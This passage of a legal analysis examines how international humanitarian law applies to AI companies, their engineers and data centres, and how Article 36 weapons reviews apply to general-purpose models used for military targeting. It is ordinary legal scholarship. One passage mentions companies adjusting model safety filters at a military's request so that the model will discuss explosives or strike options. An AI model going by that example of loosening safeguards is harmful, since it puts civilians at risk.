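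The ICRC is more cautious about the company itself, arguing that IHL can apply directly to a business's operations because it can bind the people who do the work. An online course on FutureLearn goes further, stating that companies, like states and armed groups, must by law respect IHL whenever they take part in hostilities or have a link to them. On that view, a company would have duties of its own, whichever of its employees did the work.

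The strongest argument for binding individuals comes from criminal law. Horowitz, who thinks the law primarily binds the parties to a conflict, also points to the Nuremberg trials, which established that civilians can be guilty of war crimes. If a civilian can be imprisoned for breaking a rule, the rule must bind that civilian. The argument works well for the gravest rules, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, but less well for the many rules whose breach is not a crime.

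### How far the two accounts differ

Suppose a targeting system's database wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, and an army bombs the clinic without checking. On both accounts, the state has broken the law if a check was feasible, but the model company has not violated the duty to verify the target. Additional Protocol I places that duty on those who plan an attack or decide on it, so an engineer can be bound by IHL and still owe none of the duties that matter most in a targeting error.

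Both sides also agree that an engineer who deliberately enters a school's coordinates so that a drone will hit it commits a war crime, and that his civilian job is no defence. Under either view, the International Criminal Court cannot try the company, because it tries only natural persons. The ICRC acknowledges that the legal risks to businesses arise mostly from national law, which national authorities enforce.

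It remains disputed whether IHL binds company staff whose conduct falls short of a crime, and whether the firm itself has any obligations under IHL. For example, a manager might tell an engineer to delete clinics from a targeting system's list of protected sites so that the software runs faster. On the ICRC's account, the engineer has to consider his own obligations as well as the army's. He can refuse on the ground that IHL forbids him personally to help put protected sites at risk, and a contract clause allowing "any lawful use" would not defeat that objection. On the narrower account, to refuse on legal grounds he has to show that the instruction would lead the army to break the law or make him an accomplice to a crime.

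Whether IHL binds the engineer as well as the army matters to the engineer, but it makes little difference to the people injured at the clinic unless a government penalizes violations. An obligation that no court or regulator enforces is mostly useful before the harm, in training, contracts and arguments inside the company. States do have a duty to suppress violations by people under their authority, which the section on states covers, so a government could adopt the ICRC's reading and impose penalties on that basis.

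### The link to the conflict

IHL governs only acts connected to the armed conflict, and lawyers call this connection the nexus. A guard who poisons prisoners of war commits a war crime, but a man who poisons his business partner for the insurance money commits an ordinary murder, even if there is fighting nearby.

The ICRC describes the required link between an act and an armed conflict as "sufficiently connected". The Australian Red Cross' *How IHL is relevant* uses "closely linked", and Greipl and colleagues write of acts that take place "in the context of" a conflict and are "associated with" it, which is also the wording in the International Criminal Court's definitions of war crimes. These phrases give company lawyers little practical guidance. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave a fuller test in its 2002 appeal judgment in the Kunarac case. The conflict need not have caused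 the act, but it must have played a substantial part in the person's ability to commit it, their decision to commit it, the way they did so or their purpose. The case concerned soldiers who had raped and enslaved women, so applying the test to software takes some extrapolation.

Suppose an engineer at a model company, in a country far from the fighting, spends the first week of a war fixing a fault that makes the model lose track of long documents. The fix goes to banks, universities and, some months later, the version that an army uses. IHL does not bind her when she does this work, because the war played no part in her ability to do it, her decision to do it, her method or her purpose. That remains true if the repaired model later summarises intercepted phone calls for a targeting officer. It probably remains true even if she knows that the army is a customer, because the test is the connection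 between her work and the war, and knowledge alone adds little to that connection. Her knowledge could matter a great deal under the law on accomplices.

An engineer at an integrator might support an army's targeting tool. If officers complain after a week of strikes that the tool misses rocket launchers hidden in farm sheds, he might lower the confidence score at which it nominates a shed as a target. He may be working from home, thousands of miles away, and the change may take ten minutes. But he would be making it because of the war, with data from the war, so that the army can find more of the enemy. His work would have a clear nexus to the armed conflict, and on the ICRC's account IHL would bind him.

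It is less clear what the law of war requires of the employee. He must not tune the tool to pick out civilians as targets. If he realises that nine in ten of the newly nominated sheds will contain only hay, the duty to verify the targets still rests on the officers who plan the attack, and he mainly risks criminal liability for assisting them. But if he starts choosing which sheds go on the evening's target list, he is helping to plan attacks, and the duty to take precautions arguably becomes his as well.

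Much real work falls between the cases of these two engineers. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon reportedly requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If an employee does that in peacetime so that the model will discuss explosives with army trainers, there is no armed conflict for the work to be connected to. An employee who does it during a war because the filters are blocking requests for strike options probably has the necessary link to the conflict, since the change removes an obstacle to particular military operations.

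Such cases are likely to become more common. According to SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, many AI products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinement by the supplier while armed forces are using them. Armies that do not fully understand what they have bought will also ask the supplier for advice. Microsoft reportedly sold engineering hours to the Israeli defence ministry during the first months of the Gaza war, an example of how quickly a cloud provider can begin giving help on request. A company therefore has to consider the question separately for each team, based on what that team is doing, and again when a customer goes to war.

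### When an engineer becomes a lawful target

IHL also protects providers and sets the conditions under which they lose that protection. Technology workers, like other civilians, lose it while they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

The treaties do not define direct participation. The ICRC published its own interpretation in 2009 after several years of discussion with experts, partly because armies were increasingly handing their traditional work to private contractors. Under this guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three criteria.

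One criterion is the threshold of harm. The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that IHL protects from attack. Military harm can include disrupting an enemy's deployments, supplies or communications. Greipl and colleagues report concern among the experts they consulted that this criterion could cover a wide variety of civilian activity in the digital world. It probably covers the engineer who helps an army find more launchers. On a loose reading, it might even cover the engineer who repaired the model, since an army with a better model can do more damage. Because this criterion excludes so little, the other two have to be strict.

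The second criterion, direct causation, excludes most people in the industry. The act must have a direct causal link to the harm or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that causes the harm directly. The ICRC interprets "direct" to mean one causal step. The standard comparison is a worker in a shell factory. Her shells will kill people, but others must transport, load and fire them, so the enemy may bomb the factory but may not target her at home. An engineer who repairs a general-purpose model is even further removed from the harm.

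The integrator's engineer is a harder case. When he changes the confidence score for use over the coming weeks, he resembles the shell worker, because he improves an army's capacity and other people will plan and carry out the attacks. On another day, under the same contract and job title, he reruns the search over one valley at the request of an officer planning a strike. He returns a list of two sheds, and a drone hits one of them twenty minutes later. His search is part of that operation, much as a spotter's radio call is part of an artillery attack, so he has met the second criterion even though he is working from home.

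The last criterion is belligerent nexus, which requires that the person specifically designed the act to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. Despite its name, this criterion differs from the link to the conflict that decides whether IHL binds someone. IHL binds a guard who beats prisoners, but beating them is not direct participation in hostilities. The criterion protects people who affect the fighting without meaning to, such as a security engineer who blocks an intrusion into a water company's network without knowing that it was part of a military operation.

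Some of the staff most at risk may be security workers at cloud companies who never work on a targeting tool. Greipl and colleagues give defending military networks against cyber operations as an example of work that could amount to direct participation in hostilities. Cloud companies employ large security teams, which also have to deal with an army's attackers when the army rents space on their servers. An employee who removes an enemy's hackers from a military command system is much closer to the hostilities than one who trained the language model running on it.

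Civilians who lose protection by participating directly in hostilities lose it only while they participate. Critics call this a "revolving door" because a civilian can help with an attack in the morning and be protected again that afternoon. The ICRC replies that a civilian who is not participating poses no military threat at that moment. Automated software makes it harder to tell when participation ends. If an engineer starts a program that searches an enemy's network for weaknesses and leaves it running overnight, the better view is that his participation ended when he stopped working on it, because killing him after that would not stop the program. In cases of doubt, the attacker must presume that a civilian is still protected.

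Not all states accept the ICRC's test. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, compares it with the approach in the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which weighs a range of considerations together instead of requiring three fixed criteria. The United States could use this more flexible approach to justify attacking an enemy's engineers, and another government could use it to justify attacking American technology workers.

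An engineer who does take part in hostilities remains a civilian. IHL does not forbid civilians to fight, but it gives them none of a soldier's privileges, so an enemy that captures him could prosecute him for acts that it could not prosecute a soldier for. Greipl and colleagues advise states that intend to use civilians close to hostilities to bring them into the armed forces, or at least to warn them of the risks and of their obligations. Staff at a company that an army asks for help during a war should get at least that warning.

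### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The test for buildings and equipment is separate. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or in part, offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, like the United States and Israel, has not joined the protocol, but this definition too is customary law.

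Suppose one hall of a data centre holds the records of a dozen hospitals and another runs the software that an army uses to direct its drones. The army's use makes an effective contribution to military action, which it would not if the army stored only pension records there. Destroying the building must also offer a definite military advantage. Unlike a bridge or a fuel depot, a cloud service can often survive the loss of one building, because cloud companies commonly keep copies of data and software in several. If the drone software would restart elsewhere within a minute, destroying this building might gain the attacker nothing definite, and IHL would then protect it. If the army depends on this one site, the advantage is obvious.

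An attacker must ask these questions about a particular object. A company is a legal entity and cannot be a military objective, and one server's military use does not make a whole network a target. The ICRC's *Championing IHL compliance in contemporary armed conflict* (2024) rejects the argument that an entire category of civilian infrastructure can be a target because it may offer a military advantage. "American cloud companies" is such a category. The United States has itself long favoured a wider reading of military objectives that includes industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. Under that reading, an enemy could lawfully attack far more American data centres.

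People often call such a building dual-use, but IHL has no intermediate category for it. If the hall that runs the drone software meets the definition of a military objective, the attacker may target it, and the hospitals' protection then depends on the rules of proportionality and precautions. The attacker must count foreseeable harm to civilians, including indirect harm. This includes harm to the technicians in the building and to patients who may die two days later because a surgeon could not open their records.

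The duty to take precautions might require a less destructive method than a missile, such as a cyber operation that disables the drone software and leaves the hospital records alone, if that is feasible and would achieve much the same result. As Horowitz explains, states agree that a cyber operation expected to cause physical damage is an "attack", to which all these rules apply. Some states and the ICRC also count an operation that only stops a system working, other states do not, and many have not taken a position.

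Governments also disagree about whether data is an "object" under IHL. The ICRC gives the example of civilian bank records, which IHL certainly protects on paper. It would be odd if scanning them removed that protection. Hospital data is protected either way, because the separate obligation to respect and protect medical services covers it.

A provider can reduce the danger by hosting military customers separately from civilian ones. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the joint report on the ICRC's blog, recommends that companies separate the assets that armed forces use from those that civilians use, as far as feasible. Separate software accounts give no protection against a missile, and separate halls may give little, so effective separation requires a separate building at some distance. This is expensive and loses some of the efficiency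 of sharing hardware, which is a large part of why cloud computing is cheap.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Early in its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, Iran carried out several strikes on data centres that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, operated in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. SIPRI notes that the data centres provided a wide range of civilian services.

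Amazon's ownership of the buildings would not have made them lawful targets, and neither would its other contracts. The servers that Amazon set up for the Israeli government under Project Nimbus are in Israel, so they do not justify hitting a building in Bahrain. Iran's planners needed information that the building they chose was contributing to military action at that time, for example by carrying targeting data for US forces. If they were in doubt, they had to presume that a building which normally serves civilians was not making such a contribution.

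If they did have such information, they still had to consider whether the strike would bring a military advantage. Amazon designs its cloud so that customers can spread their software over several sites, and a military customer has good reason to do so, which means that disabling one site may achieve little. Iran hit more than one site, which could support its case, since disabling the backup as well as the original can bring an advantage that a single strike would not. Disabling both also increases the civilian harm, because banks, clinics and shops lose their backups too.

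The planners would then have had to weigh that advantage against what the region's civilians could lose. That loss is hard to estimate from outside because an attacker usually cannot see whose data a building holds. Even the provider may know only that a customer rents a certain amount of storage there, as Microsoft's reviews of its Israeli contracts showed. The attacker must still do everything feasible to find out, and a commercial cloud site in the Gulf very probably has many civilian customers.

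The location of the buildings raises a further difficulty, because they stood in Bahrain and the Emirates, not in the United States or Israel. Greipl and colleagues point out that, even if an object in a state outside the conflict has lost its protection under IHL, an attack on it must still respect the UN Charter's strict limits on the use of force. Even if the strikes satisfied the rules on targeting, they would therefore have been unlawful unless Iran could also justify using force on those two countries' territory.

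### Why being a target says nothing about guilt

Under the law of war, an attack on a data centre is not a way to hold a company accountable for profiting from a war. Greipl and colleagues describe the loss of protection from attack as a consequence of military necessity and "not a punishment for possible criminal behaviour". Similarly, an army may destroy a bridge that its enemy's tanks use without accusing the engineer who built it of wrongdoing.

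Horowitz describes two ways a technology company can reach this point. It may have sold ordinary services to a government for years when a war breaks out, and find that the army has come to rely on them. Or it may choose to offer its services to one side. Whether the company made that choice has no bearing on whether a given server is a military objective, though it matters a great deal to most people's moral judgement of the company. In the speech *From Hackers to Tech Companies*, the ICRC's vice president, Carbonnier (2025), spoke partly to companies in the first position, which may not realise when they sign a contract for cloud storage or network security that a later war could put their staff and property at risk.

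Conversely, an executive who knowingly sells a system for tracking down and killing members of an ethnic group may be guilty of a very serious crime. But if she works in an office in a peaceful country and takes no part in any operation, she and the office keep their civilian protection from attack. The lawful response is to arrest her, and whether a court could convict her depends on the rules for accomplices.

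Losing a building to an attack may make a provider more cautious about its military customers, and it gives insurers and shareholders a reason to ask questions that the law does not require anyone to ask. But an attack is a bad substitute for a court judgment, because the attacker is the only judge of the evidence, is trying to win a war, and has no interest in what the company knew. If an American strike unlawfully killed civilians in Iran, their families would not learn who was responsible from the destruction of a server hall in Bahrain, and nobody would owe them compensation because of it.

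## Article 36 weapons reviews and general-purpose software

The rules on attacks apply once someone is planning a strike, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies much earlier, often in peacetime, while an armed force is still deciding what to build or buy. It obliges a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. It resembles a product-safety check more than any other rule in the law of war does, and an effective review might catch a model that garbles intercepted calls before its errors lead to the bombing of a house. The experts who prepared the treaty in the 1970s discussed lasers, radiation and the automation of the battlefield, so AI would not have astonished them, but they had less reason to imagine an army renting the same program that a bank uses to write to its customers.

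### What the state has to do

Only states must conduct Article 36 reviews, and each of the more than 170 parties to the protocol must carry out its own. A company that trains a model with its own money has no duty under the article, and Sari and Evans read it as imposing none on the company's government either while the company works independently. A government's duty can begin when it funds the research, and certainly begins when it considers buying a new weapon, means or method of warfare. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) reads the article's four stages (study, development, acquisition and adoption) as allowing a light review at the start and requiring a closer one later.

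Software made for civilian purposes is not exempt from review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) recommends a review when a state acquires such software for use in conflict. The state also has to reach its own conclusion. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews warns purchasers not to rely simply on the manufacturer's view or on another state's evaluation, and the UK does its own review of equipment even when an ally's forces already use it. A ministry can treat a provider's certificate that its model complies with IHL as some evidence, but it must still carry out the review.

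Article 36 prescribes no review procedure. Some states keep a standing committee, others can assign the review to one official, and in principle a commander with a legal adviser can conduct it in the field. Buchan doubts that field reviews will work for complex AI, since a forward headquarters may have no engineers to consult and too little expertise in the other branches of law that apply.

The reviewer first decides whether Article 36 covers the item, and much general-purpose software is excluded at this step. If the article applies, the reviewer checks whether a specific rule bans or restricts the item, as the chemical weapons treaty bans poison gas. No treaty bans language models or targeting software, so the reviewer turns to general rules, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and on weapons that cannot be aimed at a military objective. The rules on distinction,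 proportionality and precautions matter most for software. Commanders normally apply these rules during operations, so the reviewer cannot settle compliance in advance but can ask whether the tool makes the rules harder to obey. Other branches of international law also count, so a system that stores a whole population's phone calls would oblige the reviewer to consider the right to privacy.

Reviewers assess the normal or expected use of an item and need not consider every possible misuse. That works for a mortar, but a general-purpose model has whatever uses its customer gives it, so the reviewer has to find out what the unit intends to do with it, and how fast. Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. If a headquarters buys a ranking tool in order to work at that speed, hurried approval is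 the expected use, and a review that assumes a careful officer with an hour to spare does not assess it.

A state may not use an item that would be unlawful in all circumstances, although Article 36 does not forbid making or owning one. If the item would be unlawful only in some circumstances, the reviewer attaches conditions, which are included in commanders' rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that reliably distinguishes combatants from civilians at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but is much less reliable at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it with a checklist that restricts it to the circumstances in which it is reliable.

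The equivalent for a language model might be a rule requiring officers to open the original recording before acting on a summary, or requiring the screen to show the date of the record behind each proposed target. The second rule might have led an officer to ask about the girls' school in Minab, if the entry for the building was as out of date as the Pentagon's preliminary findings suggest.

The outcome of an Article 36 review does not bind the provider. A reviewer cannot fine the company or order it to fix the model, and because states usually keep reviews confidential, the company's other customers will probably never hear of a bad result. If a state party skips the review, only the state breaches Additional Protocol I.

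### Weapons, means and methods

The protocol defines none of its three terms. According to Klonowska (2022), a researcher on the Asser Institute's project on military AI, the drafters left them open on purpose, so that states could not escape review by giving a new tool a new name. "Weapon" is the least disputed term. Nearly everyone accepts that it covers the instruments of an attack, and many states include the system around them. A 2017 joint paper by the Netherlands and Switzerland gives the example of a targeting sensor that is a critical part of a missile system, which a reviewer must consider along with the missile. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as one weapon system because its software runs continuously from detecting a rocket to destroying it.

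The difficult term is "means of warfare", which lawyers long treated as another word for weapons. In 2003 Justin McClelland, who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces, proposed defining it more widely, as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". A mine-clearing vehicle meets this definition.

Buchan applies this definition to three systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel marks buildings as suspected targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Buchan argues that all three count as means because they help people find the enemy, even though analysts check the results and officers take the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not count.

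Klonowska reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She notes that many states already review cyber tools, which cause damage through a chain of effects, so a tool need not cause harm directly to require review. In her view, a review is due when an item could lead the state to break the law, is integral to critical military decisions, interprets or filters information instead of merely displaying it, and is meant for use in hostilities. Her longer book chapter, *Article 36* (2022), words these criteria a little differently and requires all four. Her argument relies heavily on automation bias. If officers habitually accept a tool's recommendations, the tool has become part of the decision, regardless of the manual's rules on human control.

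*The LLM Mirage* (2026) takes this wider view, arguing that a system for recognising targets is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre.

Sari and Evans define "means" much more narrowly, as weapons and whatever a weapon needs in order to work as intended. This excludes a fictional system that advises a commander on strikes. They would accept a system as a method of attack if it nominated targets and other units struck them with no human decision in between. Their analysis starts with the rules on precautions, which refer to means and methods "of attack". They then apply the result to Article 36, which refers to means and methods "of warfare", a phrase that could well be broader.

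US practice is even narrower, covering only weapons and weapon systems, so the argument over "means" does not arise. A 1979 US Army regulation counts a component as part of a weapon system only if it directly injures people or damages property.

McClelland's definition is more convincing because the treaty lists weapons and means separately, and the narrow reading makes "means" nearly redundant. But the word "direct" in the definition is hard to apply. Nearly everything an army buys, including boots, helps it to fight, so the wide reading needs a principled limit.

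### Four jobs for one model

Suppose an army licenses one general-purpose model and uses it, unchanged, for four jobs. The model drafts supply orders for a depot, summarises intercepted phone calls for intelligence analysts, and ranks proposed targets for a targeting officer. Once the officer has approved a target, the model copies the coordinates from the approval form into the message that programs a guided munition. The four approaches would give roughly these answers on whether the state must review each use.

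| Job | Buchan: direct impact on offensive capability | Klonowska: four criteria | Sari and Evans: what a weapon needs to work | US practice: weapons and weapon systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting supply orders | No | No | No | No |
| Summarising intercepted calls | Yes, if targeting staff use the summaries | Yes, if targeting staff use the summaries | No | No |
| Ranking proposed targets | Yes | Yes | No, unless strikes follow without a further decision | Probably not |
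| Passing coordinates to a munition | Yes | Yes | Probably | Arguable |

Nobody would subject supply orders to an Article 36 review. An army cannot attack without shells, but drivers, storekeepers and gunners must all act before an ordered shell explodes.

Whether Article 36 covers the summaries depends on who reads them. If they go to diplomats who want to know the public mood, it does not apply. Both Buchan and Klonowska quote a SIPRI report under which a surveillance system becomes reviewable once it collects and processes information used in targeting. A program that only stored and replayed the calls would probably fail Klonowska's third criterion, but a summary also interprets them. If a caller promises to bring "the boys" at six, the model may write that fighters are expected, or that children are, and an analyst who reads only the summary will not know that the phrase was ambiguous.

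The dispute matters most for the ranking. An officer who has time to examine only ten of two hundred buildings will examine the top ten, so the ranking determines which buildings a person considers at all. On the narrow view, the list is advice, and the officer has the same duty to verify each target whatever the order. That is true, but choosing which buildings to consider is a large part of targeting, and it is hard to see why a mine-clearing vehicle should have a more direct impact than software that does this.

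Passing on the coordinates is the most clerical of the four jobs and the easiest to bring within a review, because a guided munition cannot work as intended without them. The old US Army definition still leaves this open to argument, since a program that copies text does not itself injure anyone. A reviewer would want to know how often the model swaps two digits, and might reasonably recommend replacing it with a few lines of ordinary code.

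Because each review covers a particular use, a provider that asks whether its model "has passed a weapons review" could get a different answer for each use. The use can also change without a new purchase that would draw attention to it. An army might license a model for a depot and let a targeting cell use it a year later, much as Maven grew from a video tool into a targeting platform. The UK's published practice requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability, but only if the system was subject to review in the first place.

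Goussac and Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military AI* treats this breadth as one of the main reasons why methods designed for conventional weapons transfer badly to AI. Their earlier Lieber Institute post, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), recommends spending less effort on labels. A state can instead examine what each function of a system does and review any that international law regulates in any way. A government could adopt this approach immediately as policy. It could also point to Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which Goussac and Liivoja regard as a separate legal basis for reviews that does not depend on the word "means".

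### When an update counts as new

Article 36 covers only new weapons, means and methods, and a provider may replace its model several times during a military contract, so it matters whether an updated model counts as new. Buchan holds that an existing system becomes new when it undergoes a material change. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of international law and cyber operations, similarly distinguishes significant changes to a system from minor ones that do not alter its operational effects. On this view, an army needs a fresh review if it modifies a program that defends its own network so that the program pursues intruders into the intruders' networks, but not if it makes a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient.

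Others want the review to continue for as long as the system is in use. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through their years in service. Supporters argue that an AI system can become unreliable even if its code stays the same, for example because the enemy has started to move its rockets in a different kind of truck.

The material-change test is hard to apply to language models. The maker of a missile can usually state what an upgrade does, such as lengthening its range, but a new version of a language model does the same jobs as the old one, each slightly differently. For example, a new version might write more fluent summaries of calls but more often drop the word "not" when the calls are in one dialect. Its function would not have changed, and the provider might not know about the error. The army cannot tell whether the change is material until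 it has tested the new version on calls in that dialect. Such testing is a large part of what a review needs, so applying the material-change test tends to require much of the work it is meant to save.

The problem with the lifecycle view is the burden of repeated review. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners and describes integration as a constant process of modifying, retraining and fine-tuning models. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), she said that engineers work alongside commanders, that a small change to the code can have big consequences, and that armed forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately. If every such change needed a lawyer's approval, either the changes would stop or lawyers would start approving them without reading them.

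The provider's own updates are easier to track than the integrator's adjustments to instructions, search and ranking, because the updates have dates and a model like the Pentagon's Claude does not change between them. The integrator's adjustments can matter just as much. A workable compromise would be for the first review to set pass marks on test cases drawn from the software's actual task, and for engineers to rerun the tests after every change. Lawyers would then review the software again only if it fell below a pass mark or was given a new task. Somebody would still have to choose the cases and keep them current.

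Germany takes another approach, according to *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, by tying its legal reviews of cyber tools to the planning of particular operations. This lets lawyers review the version actually in use but gives them less time. States have not settled on any of these approaches. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), which summarises ten years of government papers on autonomous weapons, lists the question of which modifications require a new review among the key challenges still open.

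### What a reviewer needs from the provider

A reviewer assessing the call summariser would want to know what data the model was trained on, and in particular whether it included much speech or text in the dialects the unit intercepts. The reviewer would also want test results and the conditions of each test, because a score on clean recordings predicts little about performance on a bad line with two people shouting. Besides the average failure rate, the reviewer would need to know whether the model's typical mistake is to misspell a street or to turn a denial into a confession.

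How an enemy could deceive the system also matters. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that a vision model mistakes it for a military transport. Even excellent test results leave doubt if nobody can explain them, because they may be "more luck than judgement".

Much of the information needed for a review belongs to the companies. Goussac and Liivoja write that the state has the obligation to review but may lack the means, and they list trade secrets, potential liability, classification and a shortage of technical expertise among reviewers as possible obstacles. Providers may have commercial and legal reasons to withhold information. Their choice of training data is part of what they sell, and a full list could help a competitor or a copyright lawyer. A memorandum recording that a model misinterprets one in twelve calls in a particular dialect could be used against the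 provider if a family later sued over a strike.

Classification can also keep information from the provider. Because the Pentagon tests Claude without Anthropic's involvement, Anthropic knows how it trained the model while the military knows how the model performs on military tasks. A reviewer needs both kinds of information, and neither party can get the other's without its agreement.

Commercial safety tests do not fill the gap. Shoker and Dorsey, one of whom used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, explain that the leading companies largely set their own safety standards and do not consider international law or military decision support when deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell. The companies have concentrated on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Legislators have tended to follow their lead, so bills such as Illinois's SB315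 require companies to evaluate "catastrophic risks", a category that has historically left out targeting tools. A model that is unfit to rank targets can therefore pass every such test, because the tests do not cover that use.

The tests also wrongly examine the model in isolation. Shoker and Dorsey want evaluators to test the whole system in which it is used, including the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the speed of work. A benchmark that marks a model's answers to questions does not measure how a tired officer comes to trust it. A provider could not run the fuller test alone, since it lacks the officers, the classified data and usually any knowledge of the workflow.

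The Pentagon's centre for the protection of civilians shrank from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. In its latest annual report on the centre, the Pentagon said that an AI assistant had cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time is not evidence of accuracy, which a legal reviewer would have to ask about.

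According to Buchan, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewer may have to limit the system to stable environments, require direct human control throughout, or reject it. In principle, a provider that withholds information can therefore lose the sale. In practice, the reviewer works for the ministry that wants the product, so it is best to insist on failure rates before the ministry signs the contract. Bruun and Goussac suggest contract terms that oblige suppliers to disclose whatever is relevant to IHL.

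### Which states carry out reviews

The usual estimate is that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Buchan takes it from a 2019 article, and nobody seems to have published a newer count. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Belgium, Sweden and Norway. Australia and Israel also carry out reviews. Any count is a minimum because of secrecy, but the protocol has more than 170 parties, so it is safe to conclude that most of them are not carrying out the reviews they promised.

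The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but both carry out reviews. The US Defense Department requires them under its own policy. Israel has described legal reviews as the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not accepted that the law obliges it to carry them out. Reviews are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell from Israel's general statements whether Lavender was ever reviewed or what the reviewer concluded.

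The UK, a party to Additional Protocol I, reviews a system at several points in a traditional procurement, starting when the defence ministry commits money to developing it. Sari and Evans point out that this suits a missile programme better than software that is already finished when the ministry buys it. An armed drone bought off the shelf will trigger a review, but privately developed AI platforms, decision-support systems and cloud services may fall outside Article 36 as the ministry has traditionally understood it. The legal team that does the reviews has limited capacity and no mandate to advise technology firms in general, least of all start-ups new to defence.

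Australia has been the most active state in trying to improve weapons reviews. Its published guide lets a reviewer find a system generally lawful subject to listed "employment considerations", which tell commanders the conditions on its use. Australia also hosted expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 on the review of autonomous weapons. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second meeting brought together experts from only eight states. At a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, officials presented their national procedures to one another (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

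In a 2017 paper, the Netherlands and Switzerland accepted that states must review weapon systems against all the international law that binds those states. They added that what else counts as a "means" of warfare was up for debate, and the question remains unsettled.

States outside the protocol must review weapons only if the duty has become customary law. The argument that it has is that a treaty with so many parties is itself evidence of general practice, particularly as states had accepted a similar idea in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive bullets. But when almost every state has joined a treaty, it is hard to tell whether states act out of a general sense of obligation or only because they joined, which lawyers call the Baxter paradox. The conduct of the states that stayed out is therefore especially important evidence. Among them, only the United States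 and Israel are known to review weapons, and the United States has expressly said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law.

*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* reports that scholars remain divided over whether customary law requires weapons reviews. The case for a customary duty identical to Article 36 is weak because so few parties to Additional Protocol I carry out reviews. Buchan thinks Common Article 1 imposes a narrower duty to check whether a system can comply with IHL before fielding it. The practical safeguard for a US platform that runs on a commercial model is therefore mostly the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change.

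### "Lawful by design"

One answer to late reviews and poorly informed reviewers is to build legal compliance into the product from the start. Governments increasingly call this "responsible by design", which includes lawfulness. Bruun and Goussac found no agreed meaning for "lawful by design". It might mean translating legal rules into code that blocks certain outputs, reviewing a system during its design, or holding companies to technical standards.

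The case for legal review during development is strong but limited. Engineers choose the data the software learns from, the score at which it labels a vehicle as a target, and how much it does without human approval. Sari and Evans add that a ministry that discovers a legal problem in a finished product must pay for a redesign, accept restrictions that make the product less useful, or deploy it despite the risk. Under the pressure of war, some officials will want to interpret the law to fit the product.

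The duty to verify a target requires a reasonable level of certainty, but Sari and Evans observe that there is no agreement on whether high certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The software still needs a specific threshold. If the defence ministry does not set one, an engineer at the supplier will, probably based on what keeps false alarms manageable, and a private company will have decided how many mistakes an army may risk.

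Few companies have the staff for that. Bruun and Goussac found few references to IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of suppliers including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Lockheed Martin and Anthropic. Palantir states that its customers' obligations under the law of armed conflict should inform what it builds, though Sari and Evans consider this commitment guarded. The British defence ministry has not helped much. Its main directive on AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and tells developers to obtain their own legal advice. Sari and Evans argue that only the government can decide what its obligations require, and that it should turn them into performance requirements that a company can meet.

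General-purpose models are harder to design for compliance with the laws of war. An integrator that builds a targeting screen can design it to show conflicting evidence or to reject a target nomination that lacks a recent image. The company that trained the underlying model may not know the screen exists. It can train the model to express uncertainty or to refuse questions about targets, but it cannot tailor the model to the laws of war when the same model also serves civilian users such as accountants. Most of the useful design work therefore falls to the integrator and the armed force.

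A "lawful by design" approach does not transfer the state's legal duty, but it can shift the work of review to the supplier. Bruun and Goussac therefore want states to keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently. A ministry that has dismissed its testers has nothing to compare a supplier's assurance with, so it will find the assurance persuasive. If a strike goes wrong, the ministry can then point to the assurance, and the supplier can point to the ministry's approval.

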